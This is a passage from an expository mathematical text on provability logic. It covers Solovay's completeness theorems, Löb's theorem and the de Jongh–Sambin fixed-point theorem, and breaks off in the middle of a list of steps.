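His definition uses a function log*. Start with 0 and repeatedly replace a number y by 2^y, which gives 0, 1, 2, 4, 16, 65536 and so on. Count the positions in this sequence from zero. Then log*(x) is the position of the last number in the sequence that is not larger than x. So log* is 3 for the numbers from 4 to 15, and 4 for those from 16 to 65535. For a world that sees two end worlds, Pakhomov uses these sentences:

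- E: PA proves 0 = 1, and if x is the smallest code of such a proof, log*(x) is even.
- O: the same, except that log*(x) is odd.

Both sentences are false, since PA does not prove 0 = 1, and neither refers to itself. Pakhomov uses them to show that ◇p → (◇q → ◇(p ∧ q)) is not a law of provability. When p is E and q is O, ◇(p ∧ q) is false, because PA proves that E and O cannot both be true. PA could therefore prove the whole formula only if it proved that it refutes E or refutes O. Since PA is sound, it would then have to refute one of them, but it refutes neither.

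To prove that PA cannot refute E or O, Pakhomov uses nonstandard models of PA. These satisfy all the axioms but also contain infinitely large numbers, some of which can code proofs of 0 = 1. With a theorem by Rineke Verbrugge and Visser, he can control roughly how large the smallest such code is. Because log* changes so slowly, this is enough for him to make log* of that code even or odd.

The sentences in the realization no longer have to be fixed points, but the new proof still depends on self-reference indirectly. Pakhomov points out that it relies on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and on results of Pavel Pudlák whose proofs use the diagonal lemma.

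### Failed proof searches and a computer-checked proof

Becker and Sierra Miranda keep the self-referential sentences but do without possible-worlds models. They treat the search for a proof in G as a game between a verifier, who tries to complete a proof, and a refuter, who tries to prevent it. In each position, the refuter claims that some formulas are true and others are false. The refuter first breaks down the implications. For example, if B → C is supposed to be true, the refuter must make either B false or C true. When no implications are left, the verifier picks a formula □C that is supposed to be false. The refuter must then move to a new position where C is false and □C is true, and where B and □B are true for every □B that was true before. The verifier wins if some formula has to be both true and false, or if ⊥ has to be true.

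Every play of this game is finite, so one of the players has a winning strategy: the verifier if G proves A, and the refuter otherwise. The refuter's winning strategy forms a finite tree to which Solovay's construction applies. We can read this tree as a possible-worlds model, but its accessibility relation is not transitive, so it need not be a model of G. It satisfies only as many instances of the axioms as the argument requires.

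For G, the proof by games is mainly another way to prove the same theorem. It helps more with the logic ER, which has a box for each of two notions of provability and contains the axiom □₁(□₀A → A), meaning that the second theory proves reflection for the first. No class of possible-worlds frames matches ER, so earlier completeness proofs needed more complicated models. The proof by games for ER is almost the same as the one for G.

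Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, wrote a proof of Solovay's first theorem that the proof assistant Lean 4 can check. They completed it on 6 April 2025, without any AI-generated code. Others had already written machine-checked proofs for the modal side of the subject, including the completeness of G for finite models, but Saitou and Noguchi knew of none for the arithmetical side.

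The difficulty is that Lean requires a proof that PA can carry out an argument, where a textbook can just remark that it can. Writing out these derivations directly would mean working with a formal system inside another formal system, which is itself defined in Lean. Saitou and Noguchi instead show that the required statement is true in every model of the theory, so the theory proves it by the completeness theorem for first-order logic. Their result covers PA and many weaker theories.

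### True laws that PA cannot prove

The first theorem concerns laws that PA can prove. Solovay's second theorem concerns all the laws that are true. Its logic G′, which other authors call GLS, G* or S, consists of everything that follows by modus ponens from the theorems of G and the reflection formulas □B → B. The theorem is that

G′ proves A if and only if f(A) is true for every realization f.

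The simplest formula that G′ proves and G does not is ¬□⊥. G′ proves it because it is equivalent to the reflection formula □⊥ → ⊥. This example also shows why G′ cannot have the rule of necessitation. The rule would derive □¬□⊥ from ¬□⊥, but □¬□⊥ is false, and G′ proves its negation because G proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥.

A simple reduction turns questions about G′ into questions about G. Each subformula □B of A has a reflection formula □B → B, and G′ proves A exactly when G proves that these reflection formulas together imply A. For example, the only boxed subformula of p → □p is □p, so G′ proves p → □p exactly when G proves (□p → p) → (p → □p). G does not prove this, since it fails at any world where p is true that sees a world where p is false. So G′ does not prove p → □p, which is false when p is the consistency statement. The reduction also shows that G′ is decidable.

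The proof of the second theorem uses the same construction with one change. If G′ does not prove A, there is a finite model in which A is false at the root and the reflection formulas for the boxed subformulas of A are true there. The root itself is now world 0, and we do not add another world. The link between truth at a world and provability in PA then extends to world 0, at least for subformulas of A. Suppose that □C is true at 0. Then C is true at every other world, and by reflection it is true at 0 too. So PA proves that each Sⱼ implies f(C). PA also proves that one of the Sⱼ is true, so it proves f(C), and hence □f(C) holds. Because A is false at world 0, PA proves S₀ → ¬f(A), and since S₀ is true, f(A) is false.

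A formula without sentence letters has the same truth value in arithmetic as it has at all worlds of sufficiently high rank. For example, each of the formulas □⊥, □□⊥ and so on is false at all worlds of high enough rank, and each is false in arithmetic because PA is sound.

PA can prove the additional laws of G′, including reflection, for the weaker theory IΣ₁, though not for itself. IΣ₁ is the fragment of PA that allows induction only for formulas that begin with "there is an x such that" and continue with quantifiers that all have explicit bounds. According to Japaridze and de Jongh, the laws that PA can prove about provability in IΣ₁ are exactly the theorems of G′.

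### Which theories have the logic G

Very little in the proof depends on PA in particular. De Jongh, Jumelet and Montagna showed in 1991 that G is also the provability logic of much weaker theories. It is enough that

- the theory contains IΔ₀+EXP, which allows induction only for formulas whose quantifiers all have explicit bounds, and has an axiom stating that 2ˣ exists for every x;
- the theory does not prove any false sentence that consists of "there is an x such that" followed by such a formula;
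- the provability predicate comes in a natural way from a sufficiently simple set of axioms.

Even an unsound theory can have the logic G. Visser showed that a theory containing PA has this logic as long as it proves none of □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on, where the box now stands for provability in the theory itself. If □ⁿ⊥ is the first of these that the theory proves, its provability logic consists of the formulas that G can derive from □ⁿ⊥. For PA plus "PA proves ⊥", which proves □⊥, this logic contains □A for every A.

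It is still unknown whether G is the logic of IΔ₀+Ω₁, which replaces the axiom about 2ˣ with the weaker axiom that x^(log x) always exists. G is sound for this theory. In 1993, Alessandro Berarducci and Verbrugge carried out a version of Solovay's construction for some kinds of models, but not all. The obstacle is the step from a true statement about h to a proof of that statement. If certain plausible assumptions about computational complexity are correct, theories this weak cannot always prove that this step is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the answer may depend on open problems in complexity theory.

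*Infinitary provability logic* adapts the first theorem to stronger systems with infinitely long formulas, but only under special assumptions. Solovay's function goes through proofs in order, so the theory must be able to prove that its proofs have a suitable well-ordering. In PA, the order of their codes is enough.

Many theories share the logic G, so knowing that a theory has this logic reveals little about it. IΣ₁ can be finitely axiomatized and PA cannot, but both have the logic G. So does the set theory ZF, which proves far more about the natural numbers than PA does. A theory's provability logic depends only on which of the formulas □ⁿ⊥, if any, the theory proves. More expressive languages can distinguish theories that share G. Shavrukov showed that if we add quantifiers over sentences ("for every sentence p"), some formula is valid for PA but not for ZF. He also showed that the set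 of valid formulas in this extended language is undecidable.

Predicate provability logic adds quantifiers over numbers. It uses predicates such as P(x) instead of sentence letters, and a realization replaces these predicates with arithmetical formulas. Valery Vardanyan proved in 1986 that no computer-checkable system of axioms and rules can generate exactly the formulas for which PA proves every realization. Deciding whether a formula belongs to this set is as hard as deciding whether a program halts on every input. Visser and Maartje de Jonge extended this result to a wide range of other theories in 2006.

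However, Ana de Almeida Borges and Joost Joosten have found a useful fragment that avoids the problem. Its formulas may contain "and", ◇ and "for all", but not negation or implication. This fragment has a complete set of axioms and is decidable.

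## What the sentence p ↔ ¬□p does inside the logic

The formula p ↔ ¬□p is not a theorem of G. If it were, every formula we get by replacing p would be one too, including ⊤ ↔ ¬□⊤, where ⊤ is a tautology. But necessitation gives □⊤, so G refutes ⊤ ↔ ¬□⊤. Similarly, in arithmetic, the sentence 0 = 0 is true and provable, so it is not equivalent to its own unprovability.

We can still use p ↔ ¬□p in G as a hypothesis about one particular p. The diagonal lemma gives a Gödel sentence S for which PA proves S ↔ ¬□S. By D1, PA also proves □(S ↔ ¬□S). So if a realization f assigns S to p, PA proves the realization of ⊡(p ↔ ¬□p). If G proves ⊡(p ↔ ¬□p) → B, then by the soundness of G, PA proves the realization of this implication, and by modus ponens it proves f(B). Diagonalisation is needed only to find S, and the rest is ordinary modal reasoning.

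### Solving the equivalence

Assume ⊡(p ↔ ¬□p), which means that we have both p ↔ ¬□p and □(p ↔ ¬□p).

1. □p → □¬□p, from □(p ↔ ¬□p) by distribution.
2. □p → □□p, which is the modal form of D3.
3. □p → □⊥, from lines 1 and 2, because □p and ¬□p together imply ⊥.
4. □⊥ → □p, because ⊥ → p is a tautology and we may box both sides.
5. □p ↔ □⊥, from lines 3 and 4.
6. p ↔ ¬□⊥, from line 5 and p ↔ ¬□p.

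In arithmetic, line 6 means that PA proves S ↔ ¬□⊥, so the Gödel sentence S is equivalent to the consistency statement, which contains no self-reference. The derivation uses no fact about S except S ↔ ¬□S, so the result doesn't depend on how we coded formulas or constructed S. Any two Gödel sentences for the same provability predicate are therefore provably equivalent.

Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* states the result as the biconditional □(p ↔ ¬□p) ↔ □(p ↔ ¬□⊥). For the right-to-left direction, suppose p is provably equivalent to ¬□⊥. Then □p is equivalent to □¬□⊥, which G proves equivalent to □⊥. So ¬□p is equivalent to ¬□⊥, and hence to p. The consistency statement is therefore a Gödel sentence. This direction needs Löb's axiom, while lines 1 to 6 use only K4, which has □A → □□A in its place.

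The result also settles the status of a sentence N that PA proves equivalent to its own refutability in PA (N ↔ □¬N). *The Unprovability of Consistency* reports that N is equivalent to □⊥. This follows because negating both sides of N ↔ □¬N gives ¬N ↔ ¬□¬N, so ¬N is a Gödel sentence and is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

### The two incompleteness theorems

Let T be PA or any other theory with a diagonal lemma and a provability predicate that satisfies D1, D2 and D3, and let S be a Gödel sentence for T. If T proves S, then by D1 it also proves □S. But S implies ¬□S in T, so T also proves ¬□S and is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove S, and since S is equivalent to its own unprovability, S is true if T's theorems about provability are true. This is the first half of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, and *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) points out that D1 is the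 only derivability condition it needs.

Line 3 above, □p → □⊥, is the same argument carried out inside T, using D2 and D3. The second incompleteness theorem follows in one more step. If T proved ¬□⊥, it would prove S by line 6 and, as just shown, would then be inconsistent. Gödel only outlined this proof in 1931. His idea was that a strong enough theory can formalise the proof of the first theorem, and Hilbert and Bernays later supplied the details.

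We can also keep the whole argument in the modal language. Box both sides of line 6 to get □¬□⊥ → □p, and combine this with line 3:

□¬□⊥ → □⊥.

The previous derivation of this formula used Löb's axiom. This one uses the hypothesis about p instead, although p does not occur in the formula.

Even if T could prove its own consistency, that would be no reason to trust T, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. According to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, the theorem matters because of what it implies about weaker theories. Hilbert had hoped to prove the consistency of theories like the set theory ZFC in a much weaker theory of finite objects. But if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so no theory whose theorems are all theorems of ZFC can prove it either.

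### Why "S is not refutable" needs more than consistency

The other half of the first theorem is that T does not refute S. Suppose T proves ¬S. Then it proves □S, because ¬S is equivalent to □S. To reach a contradiction, we need to infer "T proves S" from "T proves □S", which is the converse of D1. Rautenberg (2010), in *On the Theory of Self-Reference*, shows that the converse holds if T is ω-consistent. This is the usual name for the condition Church used, which is weaker than soundness. If T does not prove A, then it refutes "n codes a proof of A" for each number n, so an ω-consistent T cannot also prove that some number codes a proof of A.

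Saitou and Noguchi's Lean proofs show separately that T does not prove S and that T does not refute S. The only assumption about T in the first proof is consistency. The second proof adds the converse of D1, which they call "Kreisel's condition".

Line 6 gives the exact condition under which T refutes S. Since S is equivalent to ¬□⊥, T refutes S if and only if T proves □⊥, its own inconsistency. A consistent theory can do this. For example, PA plus the axiom "PA proves ⊥" proves its own inconsistency and so refutes its own Gödel sentence. The table of ranks shows the same gap between assuming ¬□⊥ and assuming ¬□□⊥. At rank 1, ¬□⊥ and □□⊥ are both true, so G does not prove ¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥.

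J. Barkley Rosser changed the predicate so that the argument needs consistency alone. Let R(A) mean that some number codes a proof of A and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬A. If a consistent T refutes A, it also proves that no proof of A comes before the proof of ¬A, so it proves ¬R(A). Let p be a sentence for which T proves p ↔ ¬R(p). If T refuted p, it would prove ¬R(p) and hence p. If T proved p, it would also prove R(p) and hence ¬p. Both cases contradict the consistency of T.

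But the second incompleteness theorem does not hold for R. T refutes ⊥, so it proves ¬R(⊥), which is the consistency statement written with R in place of Prov. R therefore cannot satisfy both D2 and D3, so we cannot apply the laws of G to it.

### Why the hypothesis needs a box

The derivation of p ↔ ¬□⊥ used the hypothesis in two forms, □(p ↔ ¬□p) in line 1 and p ↔ ¬□p in line 6. We have to assume the boxed form explicitly because necessitation applies only to theorems, and p ↔ ¬□p is a hypothesis.

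A two-world model shows that the unboxed form is not enough. In this model, only v is accessible from w, no world is accessible from v, and p is false at w and true at v.

| World | p | □p | p ↔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥ | p ↔ ¬□⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v (sees nothing) | true | true | false | false | false |
| w (sees v) | false | true | true | true | false |

At the lower world w, □p is true because p is true at v, the only world that w sees. So p and ¬□p are both false at w, and the hypothesis p ↔ ¬□p holds there. But ¬□⊥ is true at w because w sees a world, so p ↔ ¬□⊥ fails. This is possible because the hypothesis fails at v, which makes □(p ↔ ¬□p) false at w. The boxed hypothesis alone does not imply p ↔ ¬□⊥ either. At an end world every boxed formula is true, including □(p ↔ ¬□p), but if p is true there, p ↔ ¬□⊥ is false.

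For some sentences p of arithmetic, p ↔ ¬□p is true but PA does not prove it. Let p be ¬□□⊥, which means that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. This sentence is true and PA cannot prove it, so p ↔ ¬□p is true. If PA proved p ↔ ¬□p, it would also prove p ↔ ¬□⊥. It cannot prove the latter because it does not prove ¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥. The biconditional p ↔ ¬□p is true for every true but unprovable sentence p, and most of these sentences are not Gödel sentences.

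The countermodel does not describe PA's actual situation, because p is false but provable at w. If we add the reflection formula □p → p, the unboxed hypothesis p ↔ ¬□p is enough to derive p ↔ ¬□⊥. Reflection and the hypothesis rule out □p, so p is true, and if p is unprovable then PA is consistent. Solovay's system G′ therefore proves (p ↔ ¬□p) → (p ↔ ¬□⊥). Every arithmetical interpretation of this formula is true, but PA does not prove all of them.

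### Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. The proof uses a different self-referential sentence, equivalent to "if this sentence is provable, then A". Suppose T proves □A → A. Then T proves each of the following lines.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → A), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → A)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → A), from line 2 by D2.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □A), from line 3 by D2.
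5. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
6. □ψ → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □A → A, by assumption.
8. □ψ → A, from lines 6 and 7.
9. ψ, from lines 1 and 8.
10. □ψ, from line 9 by D1.
11. A, from lines 8 and 10.

The assumption enters only at line 7. Before that, T has proved, for an arbitrary A, that if ψ is provable then so is A. The converse holds because A implies (□ψ → A), which is equivalent to ψ, so □A implies □ψ. Thus □ψ is equivalent to □A, and by line 1, ψ is equivalent to □A → A, the reflection formula for A, just as a Gödel sentence is equivalent to the consistency statement.

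If A is ⊥, line 1 becomes ψ ↔ ¬□ψ, so ψ is a Gödel sentence. The assumption □⊥ → ⊥ is then the consistency statement, and Löb's theorem becomes the second incompleteness theorem. Löb's theorem also answers Henkin's question, because if T proves H ↔ □H, then T proves □H → H and therefore H.

### Curry's paradox

The proof closely resembles Curry's paradox, an argument named after the logician Haskell Curry that seems to prove anything at all. *The Unprovability of Consistency* illustrates it with Santa Claus. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume that C is true. Then what C says holds: if C is true, then Santa Claus exists. Since we assumed that C is true, Santa Claus exists. This proves, without any assumption, that if C is true, then Santa Claus exists. But that is C itself, so C is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

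Löb's proof replaces "true" in Curry's argument with "provable" and diverges from it at line 6. Curry's argument gets from the assumption that C is true to "Santa Claus exists", because whatever is true is the case. From □ψ, Löb's proof reaches only □A, and it needs the further premise □A → A to reach A. The paradox would return if T could prove □A → A for every A, but Löb's theorem shows that a consistent T cannot.

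This also proves Tarski's theorem that a consistent theory of this kind cannot define its own truth predicate. Suppose that for some formula Tr(x), T proved Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. Then Tr would satisfy D1, D2 and D3, and T would prove Tr(⌜A⌝) → A for every A. T would therefore prove every sentence, by Löb's theorem applied to Tr instead of Prov.

Both arguments also use an assumption twice. Curry's uses "C is true" first to obtain the conditional and then to satisfy its antecedent. In Löb's proof, lines 4 and 5 both start from □ψ, and line 6 combines them into an implication with a single □ψ. The principle that permits this is called contraction, and giving it up is a well-known way to block Curry's paradox. *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* (2016) constructs a version of K4 that lacks contraction but has Gödel and Henkin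 sentences. Löb's rule fails in this system, which does not even prove its Henkin sentences. The system also has infinitely many inequivalent Gödel sentences, whereas with contraction they would all be equivalent. So Löb's theorem depends on the underlying propositional logic as well as on D1, D2, D3 and self-reference.

### Assuming a fixed point and discharging it

From a hypothesis about p, K4 derived □¬□⊥ → □⊥, a formula without p. K4 cannot prove this formula outright. In a model for K4 a world may see itself, and at a world that sees only itself □¬□⊥ is true and □⊥ is false. But in arithmetic a suitable p always exists, so we can drop the hypothesis. The general principle is the diagonalisation rule:

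If ⊡(p ↔ A(p)) → B is a theorem, where p is modalised in A(p) and does not occur in B, then B is a theorem.

Both restrictions are necessary. If p did not have to be modalised, we could take ¬p for A(p). The hypothesis p ↔ ¬p is contradictory and implies every formula, so the rule would make every formula a theorem. If B could contain p, the rule would make p ↔ ¬□⊥ a theorem for every p, and substituting ⊤ for p would give ¬□⊥.

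To show that the rule is correct for PA, we start with any realization of the letters other than p. Because p is modalised in A(p), the translation of A(p) depends on the sentence assigned to p only through that sentence's code, so we can write it as a formula C(x) applied to the code. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D such that PA proves D ↔ C(⌜D⌝). If we assign D to p, PA proves the hypothesis in both its forms and hence the realization of B. The choice of D does not affect this realization, because p does not occur in B.

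### K4 with the rule is G

If we add the diagonalisation rule to K4, we can derive Löb's axiom for any formula A. We choose a letter p that does not occur in A and assume ⊡(p ↔ (□p → A)).

1. □p → □A, by the reasoning in lines 2 to 6 of the proof of Löb's theorem.
2. (□A → A) → p. By line 1, □A → A implies □p → A, which is equivalent to p.
3. □(□A → A) → □p, from line 2 by boxing both sides.
4. □(□A → A) → □A, from lines 1 and 3.

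We can box line 2 even though it depends on the hypothesis, because ⊡(p ↔ (□p → A)) implies its own box in K4. Line 4 does not contain p, so the rule discharges the hypothesis and leaves Löb's axiom. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (2026) calls this derivation standard and uses a constructive version of it.

So K4 with the rule proves everything that G proves. It proves nothing more, because G is closed under the rule. The shortest argument for this closure is that if G proves ⊡(p ↔ A(p)) → B, then PA proves every realization of B, as we have just seen, and so G proves B by Solovay's first theorem.

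We can also argue with worlds instead of arithmetic. Suppose G does not prove B. Then there is a finite model for G in which B is false at some world. Since B does not contain p, we can change where p is true without affecting B. We start at the end worlds, where every boxed formula is true, so the truth value of A(p) does not depend on p, and we give p that value. Then we move down the model rank by rank. At each world, A(p) depends on p only through its values at the accessible worlds, which are already fixed, so we can give p the same value as A(p). Then p ↔ A(p) is true everywhere and B is still false at the original world, so G does not prove ⊡(p ↔ A(p)) → B. This method fails at a world accessible from itself, where p ↔ ¬□p may have no solution.

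Craig Smoryński proved a version of this result that uses names for fixed points instead of a rule. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* (Ghari, 2014) describes the construction. For each formula A(p) in which p is modalised, we add to K4 a new expression δ and the axiom δ ↔ A(δ). (If A contains other letters, δ has a place for each of them.) The theorems of the extended system that contain no δ are exactly the theorems of G. So adding Löb's axiom to K4 is enough to prove everything that these self-referential sentences imply in the original language.

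The derivation of Löb's axiom above used only fixed points of formulas of the form □p → A, and once we have the axiom, fixed points of more complicated formulas add nothing. Litak (2017), in *Constructive Modalities with Provability Smack*, proves a corresponding theorem about algebras, generalising a result by Leo Esakia. In an algebra for K4, Löb's axiom holds if and only if every equation p = A(p) with p modalised has a solution, and deriving the axiom from these solutions again needs only formulas of the form □p → A. Litak works in intuitionistic logic, so the result does not depend on the law of excluded middle. *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (2024) adds fixed points to a related constructive logic and obtains a stronger principle, (□A → A) → A.

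K4 also becomes G if we add any one of several other principles about self-reference, which Litak lists with credit to Aldo Ursini and Smoryński:

- Löb's rule, which leads from □A → A to A;
- ⊡(A ↔ □A) → A, which means that Henkin sentences are true;
- the principle that two fixed points of the same formula, with p modalised, are equivalent.

The result for Löb's rule dates from 1973, and *Finite model property of pretransitive analogues of (w)K4 and GL* (2024) extends it to logics whose accessibility relation is only partly transitive.

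Adding names for fixed points makes some other modal logics inconsistent, including T, which has reflection as an axiom. Let δ be the fixed point of ¬□p. Reflection gives □δ → δ, and δ implies ¬□δ, so the extended T proves ¬□δ. That is equivalent to δ, and necessitation then gives □δ. Ghari observes that a weaker axiom than reflection is enough for a contradiction. The logic D4, which many logicians use for consistent belief, has □A → ◇A instead. This axiom gives ¬□⊥, and necessitation then gives □¬□⊥. But K4 with fixed points proves □¬□⊥ → □⊥, so the extended D4 proves both □⊥ and its negation.

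## The fixed-point theorem and how to eliminate self-reference

From the hypothesis ⊡(p ↔ ¬□p) we derived p ↔ ¬□⊥, which defines p without mentioning p. De Jongh and Sambin independently proved around 1975 that we can do the same for every equation p ↔ A(p) in which p is modalised, meaning that each occurrence of p in A(p) is inside a box. Their fixed-point theorem is:

If p is modalised in A(p), there is a formula H, containing only sentence letters of A(p) other than p, such that G proves H ↔ A(H).

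H is a fixed point of A(p). It is also unique up to provable equivalence, so if G proves both H ↔ A(H) and H′ ↔ A(H′), then it proves H ↔ H′. Boolos (1994), in *The fixed point theorem*, puts the result in the form

G proves ⊡(p ↔ A(p)) ↔ ⊡(p ↔ H).

This means we can always replace an equation that has p on both sides with an explicit definition of p. In arithmetic, suppose A(p) contains no letter except p, and we use the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence S for which PA proves S ↔ A(S). Then PA also proves S ↔ H, where H is a sentence about provability that we can write down without the diagonal lemma.

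Several people proved uniqueness at about the same time. *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* credits de Jongh, Sambin and Bernardi, while Japaridze and de Jongh cite a 1976 paper by Bernardi for the first proof. In the mailing-list post *speaking of provability logic*, Smoryński (2012) recalls that de Jongh and Löb already had the uniqueness result when he visited Amsterdam. Smoryński then found the fixed points of formulas whose only letter is p. When he came back from a Christmas trip to Chicago, de Jongh had proved the full theorem.

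### Uniqueness

In modal terms, uniqueness is the claim that G proves

⊡(p ↔ A(p)) ∧ ⊡(q ↔ A(q)) → (p ↔ q),

where q is a letter that does not occur in A(p). By completeness, it is enough to check finite models. Suppose both hypotheses are true at a world w. Then both equations hold at w and at every world that w sees. We show by induction on rank that p and q have the same truth value at all these worlds.

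Every boxed formula is true at a world of rank 0. Since p occurs in A(p) only inside boxes, A(p) and A(q) have the same truth value there, and so do p and q, by the two equations.

Now take a world v of higher rank, and suppose that p and q agree at all worlds of lower rank than v, so they agree at every world that v sees. The truth value of a boxed formula □D(p) at v depends only on the truth values of p at those worlds, so □D(p) and □D(q) have the same truth value at v. It follows that A(p) and A(q) agree at v, and so do p and q.

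Uniqueness also has a short proof from Löb's axiom. Assume the two hypotheses. If □(p ↔ q), then A(p) ↔ A(q), because the letters occur only inside boxes, and therefore p ↔ q. This proves □(p ↔ q) → (p ↔ q). The hypotheses imply their own boxes, so we can box this implication, and Löb's axiom then gives □(p ↔ q) and hence p ↔ q. The argument does not need excluded middle, and Litak notes that uniqueness also holds in the intuitionistic version of G and all its extensions.

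Uniqueness applies to sentences of arithmetic as well as to modal formulas. If PA proves S ↔ A(S) and S′ ↔ A(S′), it proves S ↔ S′, however we constructed them. This requires the box to obey the laws of G. Rosser's modified predicate does not obey them, and Smoryński mentions results by David Guaspari and Solovay that Rosser sentences are not unique.

### From uniqueness to existence

We have seen that in every finite model we can choose truth values for p that satisfy p ↔ A(p). This gives us a set of worlds where p is true, but not a formula that is true at exactly those worlds.

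Van Benthem's *An Abstract Look at the Fixed-Point Theorem for Provability Logic* uses an example of de Jongh's to show that such a formula may not exist in other languages. The worlds are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each number sees all smaller numbers. An operator M replaces the box, and MA means that A is true at more than half of the accessible worlds. The equation is p ↔ M¬p. World 0 sees nothing, so p is false there. World 1 sees only world 0, where ¬p is true, so p is true at 1. World 2 sees one world where p is true and one where it is false, so p is false at 2. The pattern continues, and p is true at exactly the odd numbers. This is the equation's only solution, but no formula built from M and the connectives defines the odd numbers.

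G does not have this problem because it has the interpolation property. If G proves X → Y, there is a formula Z such that G proves X → Z and Z → Y, and every letter of Z occurs in both X and Y. We can rearrange the uniqueness formula as

(⊡(p ↔ A(p)) ∧ p) → (⊡(q ↔ A(q)) → q).

The left side does not contain q and the right side does not contain p, so there is an interpolant H that contains neither. The first half of the interpolation shows that ⊡(p ↔ A(p)) implies p → H. The second half, with p substituted for q, shows that it also implies H → p. So ⊡(p ↔ A(p)) implies p ↔ H. It then also implies ⊡(p ↔ H), so we can replace p by H in p ↔ A(p) to get H ↔ A(H). This formula does not contain p, so the diagonalisation rule lets us drop the hypothesis ⊡(p ↔ A(p)), and G proves H ↔ A(H).

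Smoryński published a proof of this kind in 1978. He used Beth's definability theorem, which turns implicit definitions into explicit ones and follows from interpolation.

Franco Montagna showed that the theorem fails when G is extended with quantifiers over individuals. *Fixed-point properties for predicate modal logics* (2019) proves the theorem for a different predicate logic, whose axiom □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ limits the rank of worlds. Löb's theorem alone does not guarantee fixed points. In *Fixed points in abstract provability structures*, Kumasaka and Kurahashi (2026) study structures with operations for provability, refutability and conjunction, but without negation or implication. In one of these structures, a version of Löb's theorem holds, but no element is equivalent to its own refutability.

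### A recipe for one box

There is an easier way to find H than the interpolation argument. We start with an equation whose right side is a single boxed formula, p ↔ □C(p). Replacing p on the right side with a tautology, ⊤, gives the solution □C(⊤).

To see why, write E for □C(⊤). We must show that E and □C(E) have the same truth value at every world w of a finite model.

Suppose E is true at w. Since accessibility is transitive, a boxed formula that is true at w is also true at every world accessible from w. So E, like ⊤, is true at all those worlds, and C(E) has the same truth value there as C(⊤). C(⊤) is true at all of them, so □C(E) is true at w.

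Suppose E is false at w. Then w sees a world where C(⊤) is false, and therefore sees a last such world, v, which sees no other world where C(⊤) is false. So E is true at v and at every world that v sees. C(E) therefore has the same truth value as C(⊤) at v, namely false. Since w sees v, □C(E) is false at w.

Van Benthem attributes the idea of this proof to de Jongh. The proof uses only two facts about the box in □C(p). The truth value of □C(p) at a world depends on p only at the worlds accessible from it, and if □C(p) is true at a world, it is also true at every world accessible from it. The operator M lacks the second property.

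Now suppose that A(p) has the form B(□C(p)), where B(x) does not contain p. Write x for □C(p). The equation p ↔ B(□C(p)) becomes p ↔ B(x), and so x satisfies

x ↔ □C(B(x)).

The right side is a single boxed formula, so the solution is □C(B(⊤)). Putting this back into p ↔ B(x) gives

H = B(□C(B(⊤))).

Kumasaka and Kurahashi call the same technique "circulation". If x is a fixed point of one operation followed by another, then applying just the first operation to x gives a fixed point of the two in the opposite order.

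For ¬□p, B(x) is ¬x and C(p) is p. Then B(⊤) is ¬⊤, which is equivalent to ⊥, so H is ¬□⊥, as derived earlier. Replacing p by ⊤ directly in ¬□p gives ¬□⊤, which is equivalent to ⊥ and is not a fixed point. Direct replacement works when A(p) begins with a box, and it works for every modalised formula in the constructive logic of *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb*, where A → □A is a law.

### A table of solutions

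The second column of this table gives an informal reading of the equation p ↔ A(p), with "I" for the sentence p.

| A(p) | Reading | H | Meaning of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬□p | I am not provable | ¬□⊥ | PA is consistent |
| □p | I am provable | ⊤ | a tautology |
| □¬p | I am refutable | □⊥ | PA is inconsistent |
| ◇p | I am not refutable | ⊥ | a contradiction |
| □p → q | If I am provable, then q | □q → q | If q is provable, then q |
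| □(p → q) | It is provable that I imply q | □q | q is provable |

We can check each line by putting H in place of p in A(p) and making sure that the result is equivalent to H.

- For ¬□p we need ¬□¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□⊥, which follows from the theorem □¬□⊥ ↔ □⊥.
- For □p we need □⊤ ↔ ⊤. Both sides are theorems.
- For □¬p we need □¬□⊥ ↔ □⊥, the same theorem as for ¬□p.
- For ◇p we need ¬□¬⊥ ↔ ⊥. G proves □¬⊥, so it refutes both sides.
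- For □p → q we need (□(□q → q) → q) ↔ (□q → q). By Löb's axiom and its converse, □(□q → q) is equivalent to □q.
- For □(p → q) we need □(□q → q) ↔ □q, which is again Löb's axiom and its converse.

The solutions do not always match what the readings suggest. PA refutes "I am not refutable", even though it sounds like a modest claim. This sentence satisfies p ↔ ◇p, which is equivalent to ¬p ↔ □¬p, so ¬p is a Henkin sentence and PA proves it. "I am refutable" is false, but PA cannot refute it, because that would amount to proving PA's consistency.

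The last two formulas contain a letter q, which can stand for any sentence. If q is ⊥, □(p → q) becomes □¬p and its solution becomes □⊥, which matches the table. The equation for □p → q is the one used in the proof of Löb's theorem.

Arbital works out another example, ¬□(q → p), which we can read as "q does not provably imply me". Here B(⊤) is ⊥, so H is ¬□(q → ⊥), or equivalently ◇q. A proof of q → p in PA amounts to a proof of p in PA plus q, so a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability in PA plus q is equivalent to the consistency of PA plus q.

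### Several boxes

The recipe for one box extends to a formula A(p) of the form B(□C₁(p), ..., □Cₖ(p)), where p occurs only in the boxed parts shown. Lisa Reidhaar-Olson published a particularly short proof in 1990, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends for its efficient algorithm. Sambin (2012), in a post also titled *speaking of provability logic*, wrote that her proof follows some of his ideas, but uses possible worlds where his original proof was syntactic. The method removes one box at a time:

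1. For each i from 1 to k, replace □Cᵢ(p) in A(p) by ⊤. The resulting formula has only k − 1 boxed parts that contain p.
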